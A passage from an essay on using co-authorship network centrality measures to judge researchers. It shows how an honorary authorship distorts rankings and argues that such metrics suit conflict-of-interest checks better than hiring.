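| F's degree | 2 | 6 |
| F's betweenness | 0 | 5 |
| D's degree | 4 | 5 |
| D's betweenness | 9 | 1.5 |
| E's betweenness | 8 | 0.5 |

One honorary authorship moves F from joint last place in the larger component to first on both measures. D and E, who did connect the groups, lose most of the credit for it. Nobody had much reason to seek a central position this way when the map was used only to study the field.

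Jie and colleagues suggest that journals could look for honorary authors by flagging papers whose authors differ greatly in centrality, then asking for a statement of contributions. The statement is a good idea, but the flag would pick out almost every student who writes with an established supervisor. It would also miss a group of equally well-connected friends who add one another's names. Journals could ask all authors for a statement instead.

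Errors in author records also matter more when the decision concerns one person. A job applicant whose papers are split across separate records may never find out why they missed the shortlist. Researchers who changed their name, took a career break or did unpublished work at a company face a similar risk.

Even with perfect data, the rankings would be a weak guide to individuals. If a hiring committee used betweenness to choose between two researchers in Yan and Ding's study, the correlation of 0.53 with citations means it would pick the more cited one roughly two times in three. The committee could instead look up the citation counts directly, or read the papers if it cares about ideas.

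The network is more useful for decisions that depend on who has worked with whom. A funder can check whether a proposed reviewer has recently written a paper with the applicant, or look for reviewers outside the applicant's usual circle. The network may still contain mistakes, but the people involved can correct them by saying whether they have worked together.
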